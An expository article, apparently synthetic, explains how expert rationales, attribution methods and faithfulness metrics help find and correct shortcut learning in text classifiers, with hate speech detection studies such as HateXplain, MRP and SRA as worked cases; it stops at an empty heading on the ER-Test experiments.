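# Using expert rationales to find and correct shortcut learning in text classifiers, and evaluating them beyond accuracy

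## What rationales and shortcuts are, and why accuracy cannot separate good reasons from bad ones

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one or more labels from a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or "at risk" and "not at risk" for a post on a social network. In the usual formal definition, given in *From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024), the input is a sequence of words x = [x₁, x₂, …, xₗ] and the labels are numbered from 1 to c, where c is the number of classes. Developers collect texts that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. The developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct labels on texts held back from training.

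Those test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts, which makes the test in-domain. An out-of-domain test uses texts from another source, such as a different platform or hospital. The difference matters because a classifier can learn a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it, and that may stop predicting it elsewhere. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a shortcut as a learned decision rule that is likely to fail after a slight change in the data. Its examples include film-review classifiers that look for a phrase like "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review, and toxic-comment classifiers that rely too heavily on words naming identity groups.

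### The hashtag example

A classifier meant to find posts by people at risk of suicide could score well by responding only to a certain hashtag. Suppose the hashtag appears in 90% of the risk posts in the training data and 5% of the others. On an in-domain test with 1,000 posts of each kind, the classifier would correctly label 900 risk posts and 950 other posts, for an accuracy of 92.5%.

On a platform where the hashtag is equally common in both classes, say in 30% of posts, the same classifier finds 300 of the 1,000 risk posts and correctly passes over 700 of the 1,000 others. Its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. The result is the same for any share q, because the accuracies on the two classes are q and 1 − q, which average to one half.

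Nothing in the figure of 92.5% gives any warning of this. Worse, a classifier that weighs what people actually wrote and gets 88% right on both platforms would lose the first comparison. (Accuracy also lumps missed posts together with false alarms, which is a separate problem for monitoring and has its own section later.)

Bastings and colleagues deliberately created the same situation by inserting invented tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments so that the tokens alone determined the label. They added these altered texts to ordinary training data, then trained classifiers based on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and on an older design called an LSTM. On test texts containing the planted tokens, the classifiers followed the planted rule at least 99.7% of the time. On the ordinary test sets, their accuracy was on average no more than 0.6 points below that of classifiers trained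 without the tokens, so someone who saw only those scores would have had no grounds for preferring the clean classifiers.

Sometimes a classifier that scores higher on an ordinary test set does worse once the shortcut stops predicting the label. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, added coloured patches, backgrounds and colour casts to the training images of image classifiers. As the correlation between a cue and the label increased, accuracy rose on test images with the same cue but fell when the researchers assigned the cue at random.

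### Occurrence, style and concept

Many shortcuts are harder to see and delete than a hashtag. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the shortcuts in text into three classes. An occurrence shortcut is the presence of a particular term, any of its synonyms, or any word from a category such as country names. A style shortcut is a manner of writing, whether a level of formality or one author's habits. A concept shortcut is another subject that the text happens to discuss, or an opinion about that subject.

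Zhou and colleagues built each of these into training data, then tested classifiers on texts where the cue went with the same labels as in training and on texts where they had reversed the pattern. For instance, they used online comments labelled by emotion and added the word "honestly" to none of the neutral comments, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones, then reversed these proportions for the second test. The table gives BERT's accuracy. The first five rows come from the emotion data and the last two from beer reviews, where the task was to predict the palate rating.

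| Class | Planted cue | Cue as in training | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The word "honestly" | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Occurrence | Any of 15 phrases meaning "honestly" | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| Occurrence | A country name instead of a city name | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Style | Formal instead of casual wording | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Style | Shakespeare's manner instead of Hemingway's | 73.7% | 18.7% |
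| Concept | A remark on aroma instead of appearance | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Concept | An opinion of the aroma that matches the palate rating | 91.2% | 69.5% |

Guessing at random among the four emotions would give 25%, so two of these results are worse than guessing. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which are larger than BERT, generally lost less. But with "honestly" in the emotion data, the smaller Llama 2 model still fell from 0.76 to 0.44 on macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. Reversing a cue is usually a harsher test than moving a classifier to a new platform, where the cue is more likely to become useless than to become evidence for the opposite label. The drops therefore show that the models relied on the cues, but they don't predict how much accuracy a deployed classifier would lose.

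### Rationales and the people who write them

An out-of-domain test can show that a classifier fails on texts from a new source, but it does not identify the cue responsible. It also needs labelled texts from that source, which developers often lack. Another approach is to collect rationales along with labels. A rationale is an annotator's record of why a text has its label. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, survey the practice and trace it to Zaidan and colleagues, who asked annotators to highlight the parts of a film review that justified calling it positive or negative.

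Rationales take two main forms. A highlight rationale is a set of words or phrases marked in the text, and a written justification gives reasons in the annotator's own sentences (the survey's terms are "extractive" and "abstractive"). A program can easily compare highlights with a classifier word by word. Written justifications are harder to score and may take longer to produce, but they can state reasons that are not in the text. For example, a clinician may write that giving away a pet is a warning sign, when the post mentions only the pet.

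It also matters who the annotators are. Crowdsourcing platforms supply many people quickly but give little control over quality, though Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking for reasons can discourage careless habits such as always choosing the second answer. They expect, without having measured it, that experts' rationales will be especially useful for understanding a task and for judging a model's explanations. In the hashtag case, for example, a crowd worker who has often seen the hashtag beside distressed posts might highlight it too, and the comparison would then miss the shortcut. Several studies in the survey found that highlighting at most doubled annotation time for simple tasks like sorting texts by sentiment or topic.

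People who agree on a label often disagree about the reasons. The survey describes agreement on rationales as often low, though usually better than chance, and cites a study in which demographic groups differed systematically in what they marked. Agreement is higher in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. For the datasets where it reports agreement, Cohen's kappa ranges from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although the highest value is based on only 24 documents. Instructions explain some of the variation. Annotators told to mark enough to support the label produce different rationales from those told to mark everything that supports it, and only the second instruction lets a researcher treat an unmarked word as one that the annotator considered and rejected.

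### How to look for a shortcut

With rationales in hand, the search for a shortcut has four steps.

1. Experts label a sample of posts and mark every word or phrase that is a reason for the label.
2. Researchers compute attributions for the same posts. An attribution is a score for each input word that estimates how much it contributed to the classifier's output. Some methods calculate how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in a word's numerical representation. Others, such as LIME, hide random sets of words and fit a simple model to the resulting predictions.
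3. Researchers compare the two. A word with high attributions in many posts that no expert ever marks is a suspect.
4. Researchers remove or change the suspected cue, leave the rest of the post alone, and see whether the prediction moves. In the example they would delete the hashtag from risk posts and add it to others.

Step three is not enough, because attributions are estimates and the methods disagree. Bastings and colleagues show one film-review sentence in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from a fourth. Because they had planted their own shortcuts, they could check which methods were right. In BERT classifiers of short film reviews, one gradient method ranked a single planted token first 99% of the time, while another, which multiplies the gradient by the input, did so 29% of the time. For the LSTM, the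 second method was right every time. Planted cues provide a known answer about what a model relies on, which a human rationale alone cannot provide, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

*Feature salience* (2026) argues that in image classifiers, a feature's prominence drives attributions, rather than its usefulness for the task. A high score for a conspicuous word that experts left unmarked may therefore be a reason to check the word, but not enough to conclude that it is a shortcut.

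Good agreement can mislead as well. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained image classifiers to keep their attributions on the object in the picture, the share of attribution falling there rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy with the cue assigned at random rose by 1.6 points at most. The explanations looked much better and the decisions had barely changed. (Training with a penalty when attributions differ from human rationales is called explanation regularisation, or attention regularisation when it acts on the attention weights inside a transformer, the type of network to which BERT belongs. A later section examines its record on text.)

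Step four tests the classifier's behaviour directly, but its result can also mislead. If the prediction does not change when researchers remove the hashtag, the classifier may be using a second hashtag that usually accompanies the first. A counterfactual example, a text changed as little as possible so that its correct label changes, adds a useful test in the other direction. Researchers rewrite the sentence that made the post a risk post, keep the hashtag, and check whether the prediction changes to the new correct label.

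### Plausibility, faithfulness and their measures

Plausibility is how far a model's explanation agrees with human rationales, and faithfulness is how far it reflects what the model used to decide. One explanation of a model can be more plausible than another but less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues explained a film-review classifier using its attention weights and using LIME. The attention weights agreed better with the human highlights (0.417 against 0.280 on a score for ranking marked words above unmarked ones), but removing the words that LIME ranked highly lowered the classifier's confidence more than removing those that the attention weights ranked highly.

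A common measure of plausibility is token F1. Let H be the set of words that the expert marked and M the set of words with the highest attributions:

precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the expert marked eight words, the attributions pick out five, and two words are in both sets, then precision is 0.40, recall is 0.25 and token F1 is 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

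For faithfulness DeYoung and colleagues use two differences in probability. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j on the full text x, r for the rationale alone, and x∖r for the text without the rationale:

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

Sufficiency is the fall in probability when the model is given only the rationale, so a small value means that the rationale is enough. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the rationale is removed, so a large value means that the model needed it. Some researchers subtract sufficiency from 1 so that higher is better for both measures, which makes it easy to misread comparisons between papers. DeYoung and colleagues designed these measures for a model's own explanations. When r is an expert's rationale instead, they indicate whether the model depends on the expert's reasons.

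### One post, three probabilities

Suppose the classifier gives a post a 0.95 probability of being a risk post. The probability is 0.40 when the input is only the words the expert highlighted, and 0.92 when the input is the post without those words.

sufficiency = 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55

comprehensiveness = 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03

Removing the words that an expert considers the reason for the label barely changes the classifier's prediction. Something in the remaining text, which includes the hashtag, keeps the probability at 0.92. A shortcut would produce this pattern.

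Other things could produce it too. One is that the highlighted words alone are an unusual input. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) observes that cutting a text down to its rationale often leaves an ungrammatical fragment, and that models can behave irregularly on it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose a model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and a word is then replaced with a placeholder that never occurred in training. Nothing in the training data shows how to treat the placeholder, so the model's output depends largely on its initial settings and on chance. Part of the fall from 0.95 to 0.40 could have the same origin. For those who can retrain the classifier, Hase and colleagues propose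 adding randomly cut-down texts to the training data. This made models much steadier on such inputs and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

The 0.40 figure also needs a baseline. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) compares such scores with the model's output on an empty text. If this classifier gives an empty post 0.40, the expert's words added nothing to the probability. If it gives an empty post 0.10, the words raised the probability by 0.30, so the classifier does respond to them, though less than desired.

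Weak sufficiency is not unusual. Carton and colleagues applied the two measures to human rationales in six datasets. In five of them, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT and generally their most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler. The low comprehensiveness of 0.03 is more striking, since human rationales scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on that measure for RoBERTa.

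Yet an incomplete rationale would also explain that number. In one of their examples, a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, and the annotator had highlighted only one. Removing it lowered the probability by just 0.001, because the other attack remained and justified the label. The expert in our example may likewise have marked only one of two signs of risk.

Deleting only the hashtag distinguishes these possibilities better than either measure. The edited post still reads normally, and it resembles posts in the training data, where one risk post in ten had no hashtag. If the probability drops sharply, the classifier was relying on the hashtag. If it stays near 0.95, the expert should reread the post for a reason they missed.

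## Hate speech: what rationales showed about classifiers that scored well

The suicide-risk hashtag was a made-up example, but hate speech classifiers have a real shortcut of the same kind. Abusive posts often name the group they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. It may then flag a post in which someone mentions being gay or describes dinner with Muslim neighbours. This identity-term shortcut most harms the groups that already attract the most abuse, since their members have the most reason to name them. The problem was one reason Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built *HateXplain*, which they describe as the first benchmark hate speech dataset with highlight rationales.

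### Who labelled HateXplain, and what they marked

The dataset has 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a largely unmoderated social network. Mathew and colleagues found them by searching for words from existing lists of abusive vocabulary. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and named any group it targeted. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, while offensive language may just be rude. A majority vote gave 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. The researchers left out the other 919, for which each annotator chose a different label.

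About 88% of the hateful posts came from Gab, and 74% of the normal ones came from Twitter. A classifier that could tell the two platforms apart by style could therefore label many posts correctly on that basis alone, though the paper does not test for this.

The annotators were workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, not domain experts. They had at least 5,000 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate. Of the 621 who took a pilot test, 253 went on to the main task. Their agreement on labels was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has a scale like that of Cohen's kappa.

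When a majority of workers had labelled a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 words on average, in a dataset whose posts average 23 words. Some workers highlighted posts they had not labelled themselves, so some highlights record why one worker thinks another worker's label is right.

These highlights are of limited help with the identity-term shortcut, because the shortcut causes errors in normal posts, which have no highlights. In the hateful posts, annotators often marked the group's name. The three most common content words in their highlights are two slurs and "moslems", an old spelling of "Muslims". A classifier that reacted to "moslems" alone would agree with the annotators about that word. They had good reason to mark it, since it identifies the group being attacked, but a highlight does not record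 whether a word is a reason by itself or only in combination with the rest of the sentence.

### Three measures of bias

To detect the shortcut in normal posts, Mathew and colleagues used measures that need only labels and the names of the groups mentioned. They counted hateful and offensive posts as toxic. Each measure is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post receives a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen normal one. The measures differ in which posts they compare.

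- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and normal posts that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic posts that do not mention the group with normal posts that do.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic posts that mention the group with normal posts that do not.

Suppose a classifier adds 0.30 to the toxicity score of any post that names Muslims. A friendly post that would have scored 0.20 now scores 0.50, above an insult that names nobody and scores 0.45. This lowers BPSN AUC. Subgroup AUC stays the same because the scores of toxic and normal posts about Muslims rise by the same amount. BNSP AUC stays the same or rises because toxic posts about Muslims now score even higher relative to normal posts about other things. BPSN AUC is therefore the first metric to check for the identity-term shortcut, while a high BNSP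 AUC can reflect the shortcut rather than fairness.

The dataset has ten groups with enough posts to test. Mathew and colleagues combined the ten values m₁ to m₁₀ of each measure with a formula that gives extra weight to the worst:

combined score = ((m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₁₀⁻⁵) / 10)^(−1/5)

If nine groups have an AUC of 0.85 and one has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.825 and the combined score is 0.787.

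### The most accurate model did not have the most plausible explanations

Mathew and colleagues trained BERT and several older kinds of network, including a BiRNN, which reads the text in both directions. They also trained versions with attention regularisation. They averaged the annotators' highlights into a target for how much attention these versions should give each word. For normal posts, the target gave every word an equal share.

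In the table, "+ highlights" marks the models with this extra training. Higher is better in every column except sufficiency.

| Model | Explanation from | Accuracy | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | Attention | 0.621 | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN + highlights | Attention | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
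| BERT | Attention | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT + highlights | Attention | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT + highlights | LIME | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

BERT with highlights was the most accurate model, at 69.8%, compared with about 41% for always answering "normal". It also had the best score on all three bias measures. But its explanations, whether from attention or LIME, matched the annotators' highlights less closely than ordinary BERT's did. The BiRNN with highlights had the best token F1 but was about seven points less accurate than BERT with highlights. The faithfulness results for BERT with highlights depended on the explanation method. It had the best comprehensiveness among models explained with LIME, but the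 worst sufficiency among those explained with attention.

Training on the highlights had opposite effects on the two models. In BERT, it raised BPSN from 0.709 to 0.745, which suggests a weaker identity-term shortcut, but lowered plausibility. In the BiRNN, plausibility rose sharply while BPSN dropped from 0.662 to 0.636. Mathew and colleagues write that models trained on rationales did better on all the bias measures, but their table shows that the BiRNN did worse on BPSN, the measure that matters most here.

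The combined scores also don't show differences between groups. Even the best model had a subgroup AUC of only about 0.7 for posts about Asians. The paper gives a single figure for each model, so small differences aren't reliable. For example, BERT's 0.8-point gain in accuracy amounts to about 15 posts in the test set.

### Learning to predict the highlights first

Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, noticed a flaw in the attention targets. When annotators mark nearly every word of a hateful post, as they tend to when the hate is implicit, the target becomes nearly uniform, like the target for a normal post, so the penalty doesn't help the model distinguish the two.

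Their alternative, Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP), trains BERT in two stages, neither of which penalizes the attention weights. The model first receives a post and, for half of its words, whether annotators marked each one as part of the rationale. It learns to predict this for the other half. It then learns to classify posts without any rationales.

As a control, Kim and colleagues gave another copy of BERT extra training on the same posts, in which it predicted missing words without using human rationales. This alone raised subgroup AUC from 0.762 to 0.790 and BNSP from 0.757 to 0.809, so much of the improvement on those two measures could come from the extra training. But BPSN fell from 0.709 to 0.677 in the control, whereas it rose to 0.748 with MRP.

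This seven-point gap is the best evidence from these hate speech experiments that human highlights can change how a classifier treats normal posts about a group, though the same caution about single figures applies. MRP also barely improved on the 0.745 that Mathew and colleagues had reached by regularising attention. Its large advantage over their model was in BNSP (0.854 against 0.763), which the identity-term shortcut can inflate. MRP's accuracy was 70.4%.

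### Comparing the model's attention with a reader's

*HuaSLIM* (Ren and Xiong, 2023) used estimates of how long readers look at each word, rather than the highlights people mark when asked for reasons. Ren and Xiong call these estimates human attention, but they came from EZ-Reader, a computer model of eye movements, and no actual readers were recorded. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, checking claims against evidence, and recognising questions that mean the same thing. None involved hate speech.

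Their method starts from a standard measure of how strongly a word t goes with a label y, but uses sums of attention where the standard measure uses word counts:

association(t, y) = p(t, y) × log(p(y | t) / p(y))

Here p(t, y) is the share of all attention in the training data that falls on t in texts with label y. The term p(y | t) is the share of the attention on t that falls in texts with that label, and p(y) is the label's share of attention overall. Ren and Xiong computed the association once from the classifier's attention and once from the simulated reader's, rescaled each set of scores to run from 0 to 1, and combined them:

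shortcut degree = (model score − reader score) / model score

A word that scores 0.80 for the model and 0.20 for the reader has a shortcut degree of 0.75. If the reader's score is 0.70, the degree is 0.125.

In practice the two sets of scores were very similar, so differences of a few hundredths decided how the formula ranked words. Among words associated with contradiction, "no" scored 1.00 for the model and 0.94 for the reader, and the full stop scored 0.71 and 0.67. The formula moved the full stop from third place to first, which is sensible because people don't infer a contradiction from punctuation. But it ranked "no" and "not" just below the full stop, although both can be good reasons to infer a contradiction.

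Ren and Xiong then checked the suspected words by masking the top 5% in the training data and retraining BERT. They tested it on examples designed so that familiar cues mislead. On pairs of questions that share most of their words but differ in meaning, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 40.7%. Masking words chosen from the model's attention alone had raised it to 37.8%, so the comparison with the reader added 2.9 points. On the other four tests, it added between 0.6 and 2.2 points.

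The full method also trains a second copy of the model on less confident targets for examples that contain many suspected shortcuts, and penalises attention that differs from the simulated reader's. Accuracy on the same question pairs reached 52.7%, compared with 46.4% without the attention penalty and 35.0% without the adjusted targets. The order was the same on the other four misleading tests, so adjusting the targets helped more than penalising attention.

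The method might do poorly on identity terms. A reader may look at a group's name for just as long in a friendly post as in a hateful one, and reading time does not show how the word affects the label.

### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, returned to attention regularisation with a simpler penalty. In Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the highlighters marked word i and 0 otherwise, aᵢ is the share of attention on that word, and L is the number of words:

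alignment loss = (1/L) × Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

total loss = classification loss + α × alignment loss

The second term applies only to toxic posts with highlights, and its weight, α, is 10 in the main experiments. In a ten-word post with two highlighted words, equal attention on every word gives an alignment loss of 0.17. Splitting all the attention evenly between the two highlighted words lowers the loss to 0.05, the lowest possible value, while putting all of it on one unhighlighted word raises the loss to 0.30.

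Eilertsen and colleagues tested SRA on HateXplain and on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments, each labelled offensive or not. They argue that rationales from domain experts are valuable. HateBRXplain had expert annotators, but the HateXplain highlights came from the crowd workers described above.

Their headline result is a 2.4-fold improvement in explainability on the English data, measured by IoU F1. This metric divides the number of words that the model's rationale and the human one share by the number that appear in either, and counts a match only if the result exceeds 0.5. SRA scored 0.539, and the best earlier model, the BiRNN with highlights, scored 0.222. Token F1 improved much less, from 0.506 to 0.651. The threshold in IoU F1 can make a modest change look large. If both rationales have five words, sharing three gives 3/7, which is no match, and sharing four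 gives 4/6, which is a match. Token F1 would rise only from 0.6 to 0.8.

Either way, agreement with the annotators improved a great deal, but that does not necessarily mean the classifier behaved differently. The most informative experiment on this question varied α from 0 to 100. IoU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572, but macro F1 for the labels stayed roughly level and subgroup AUC remained between 0.711 and 0.722.

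This is unsurprising because SRA's main version penalises only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, the separate units that compute attention. The researchers then take the model's explanation from that same head and compare it with the highlights. Training can align that head with the highlights while the other 143 change little.

The faithfulness scores do not clearly show a deeper change. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 in ordinary BERT to −0.013 with SRA, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417, so removing the words with the most attention mattered slightly less than in ordinary BERT. On the Portuguese data, SRA's comprehensiveness was 0.454, while LIME, applied to the same kind of model without any training on rationales, scored 0.909. A Portuguese T5 model that was also not trained on rationales, with explanations from SHAP (another attribution method), had a slightly higher IoU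 F1 than SRA, 0.740 against 0.716.

SRA's fairness results on HateXplain are mixed. Its subgroup AUC of 0.714 is well below the 0.807 of BERT with highlights. The penalty does not seem to cause this gap, since the score was about the same without it in Eilertsen and colleagues' own experiment with α, though they describe the lower score as a trade-off for better explanations. BPSN was 0.718, close to ordinary BERT's 0.709. The best fairness result was a BNSP of 0.835, second only to MRP, but an identity-term shortcut can raise that measure.

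Results on individual posts were mixed. One hateful post compared refugees to rabid foxes. With SRA, attention moved to the words the annotators had marked, and the probability of hate speech rose from 7% to 39%, but the model still chose "offensive". Another post was a friendly remark containing a reclaimed slur. SRA correctly labelled it normal but put 99% of the head's attention on the slur, so a moderator who took that attention as the reason for the label would be badly misled.

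Eilertsen and colleagues also report that macro F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796 after they removed 335 test posts with doubtful labels, about a sixth of the test set. They had found those posts by analysing the model's predictions, so the higher score is hardly independent evidence. SRA shows that training can make one part of a model agree with human highlights, but not that the classifier stopped using a shortcut.

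### When the annotators give different reasons

All of these comparisons use the highlights as a fixed standard, but the annotators often disagreed about which words to highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between annotators' highlights, again as shared words divided by all words marked, and found an average of 0.35 in HateXplain and 0.67 in HateBRXplain.

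One HateXplain post attacked supporters of illegal immigration and refugees. Two annotators called it hate speech and one called it offensive. All three marked "immigration", two marked "illegal", and only the one who chose "offensive" marked "idiot". A hard rationale keeps the words that most annotators marked, so "illegal" gets 1 and "idiot" gets 0. A soft rationale records the share of annotators who marked each word, so "illegal" gets 0.67 and "idiot" gets 0.33. Likewise, the hard label is "hate speech", while the soft label is two thirds hate speech and one third offensive.

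Muscato and colleagues trained versions of MRP and SRA on both forms and evaluated them with measures suited to each. The table gives some results on HateXplain. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the majority label. Label divergence is the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' split, so lower is better. The ranking score (AUPRC) is higher when the words annotators marked receive more attention than the rest.

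| Model | Accuracy | Label divergence | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, hard | 0.704 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| SRA, hard | 0.696 | 0.180 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| SRA, soft | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

MRP looks best to someone who wants the majority label. Someone who wants the model to reflect a divided set of annotators would choose soft SRA, with MRP close behind and hard SRA a distant third. If the aim is to match the annotators' highlights, the choice between the two versions of SRA depends on whether the measure is IoU F1 or token F1. (The highest IoU F1 of all, 0.557, went to a version of SRA trained on randomly sampled words, which is a reason to distrust that measure.)

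Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer forms generally do better, but the evidence from HateXplain is modest. They used one random seed, and the two SRA versions differed in accuracy by 0.012, which is not large compared with the standard deviation of 0.007 that Eilertsen and colleagues found over five seeds. The improvement in label divergence is also partly expected, because the soft version was trained on how the annotators' labels were split. In the immigration example, soft SRA picked out words from all three annotators' rationales, including "idiot", but gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 when only one of the three had chosen that label.

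People also disagree about the finished explanations. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate soft SRA's explanations for 40 posts on a scale from 1 to 5. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, they gave the highlighted words plausibility ratings of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Other researchers try to remove such disagreement. For *X-MuTeST*, a dataset in Hindi, Telugu and English, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) chose annotators for their language skills and knowledge of the subject. Agreement on the rationales was initially 61% to 80%. After further guidance sessions, the annotators repeated the work, and overall kappa reached 0.81 to 0.85. Higher agreement makes the highlights a more consistent target for training, but it doesn't show whether the annotators found better reasons or learned to give the same ones.

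## Training a classifier to agree with human rationales: the ER-Test experiments and their re-examination

SRA, which aligned one of BERT's attention heads with annotators' highlights, is a form of explanation regularisation. Every version of the technique uses the same kind of total loss, with the weight usually written as λ instead of α:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

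The classification loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. At λ = 0 the rationales have no effect, and at a very high λ the labels hardly matter. Annotators supply rationales only for the training texts, and the trained classifier receives only the text. Researchers hope the classifier will rely on the same kinds of evidence in texts from other sources.

### Penalising words that should not matter

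Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked for annotations of what is irrelevant, where a highlight rationale records what is relevant. Their penalty uses the input gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in one part of the input:

explanation loss = Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k)²

Here A_d is 1 if an annotator marked input d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, x_d is the value of that input, and ŷ_k is the probability of class k. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge those of relevant ones. Even an important word can have a small gradient when the classifier is already confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

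As an example, the review "Really dull #fridayfilm" is labelled "negative". A simple classifier adds up one weight per word and converts the total z into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) that the review is negative. The weights are 0 for "really", 0.5 for "dull" and 2.0 for the hashtag, which happened to appear in many negative reviews in the training data. An annotator has marked the hashtag as irrelevant. One training step then works as follows.

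1. The weights add up to 2.5, so p = 0.924. The classification loss is −ln 0.924 = 0.079.
2. In this classifier the gradient in the formula equals (1 − 2p) times the word's weight, which is −1.70 for the hashtag. Its square is 2.88, and with λ = 0.03 the penalty is 0.086.
3. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss. Without the penalty, and with a step size of 1, all three weights would rise by 0.076, taking the hashtag to 2.08. With the penalty, the hashtag's weight falls to 1.96 while that of "dull" rises to 0.55.

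The weight of "really" also rises, by 0.05. The penalty discourages one bad reason, but the classifier still has to learn from other labelled reviews which of the remaining words are good reasons.

Ross and colleagues recommend setting λ so that the two terms are about equal, as they are in this example. In their experiments, a λ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference. Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out texts, as developers usually do, could favour a classifier that relies on a shortcut.

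The method worked well when the researchers knew the shortcut. They added a grey patch to images of handwritten digits and made its shade reveal the digit in training but not in testing. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right. After they marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on clean images. In a simpler image task, 50 annotated examples were enough to make the network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included annotated examples. They also ran the method on newsgroup posts, but without human annotations, so that experiment provides little evidence about rationales for text.

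### What each explanation loss rewards

Highlight rationales pose a harder problem than grey patches because the unmarked words may include a shortcut, but most are harmless and a few may be reasons the annotator missed. The choice of explanation loss determines how strictly training penalises attributions on those words.

Let r_t be 1 if word t is in the human rationale and 0 if it is not, let a_t be the classifier's attribution for that word on a scale from 0 to 1, and let n be the number of words. Four common choices, starting with the one SRA uses, are:

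squared error = (1/n) × Σ (a_t − r_t)²

absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |a_t − r_t|

Kullback–Leibler divergence = (1/n) × Σ r_t × log(r_t / a_t)

order loss = Σ over marked words of (min(a_t / m − 1, 0))², where m is the highest attribution of any unmarked word

Suppose an annotator marks "dull" and "lifeless" in "Dull lifeless film #fridayfilm". The table gives invented attributions from two classifiers and the resulting losses.

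| | "dull" | "lifeless" | "film" | "#fridayfilm" | Squared | Absolute | Kullback–Leibler | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Classifier B relies mostly on the hashtag, yet two of the four losses favour it. Squared error punishes one large miss more than several moderate ones, so the hashtag's score of 1.0 is expensive. Absolute error counts every deviation in proportion to its size, and B's better scores on the other three words outweigh the hashtag. Kullback–Leibler divergence in this form has no term for unmarked words, so the hashtag costs nothing. (With attention weights, which add up to 1, it would cost something indirectly by leaving less for "dull" and "lifeless".)

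Order loss depends only on how the words are ranked. It is zero for A because both marked words outscore both unmarked ones, so further training would not push the hashtag any lower. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, designed it for incomplete rationales, where a stricter loss would train the classifier to ignore important words that nobody had marked.

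### The ER-Test experiments

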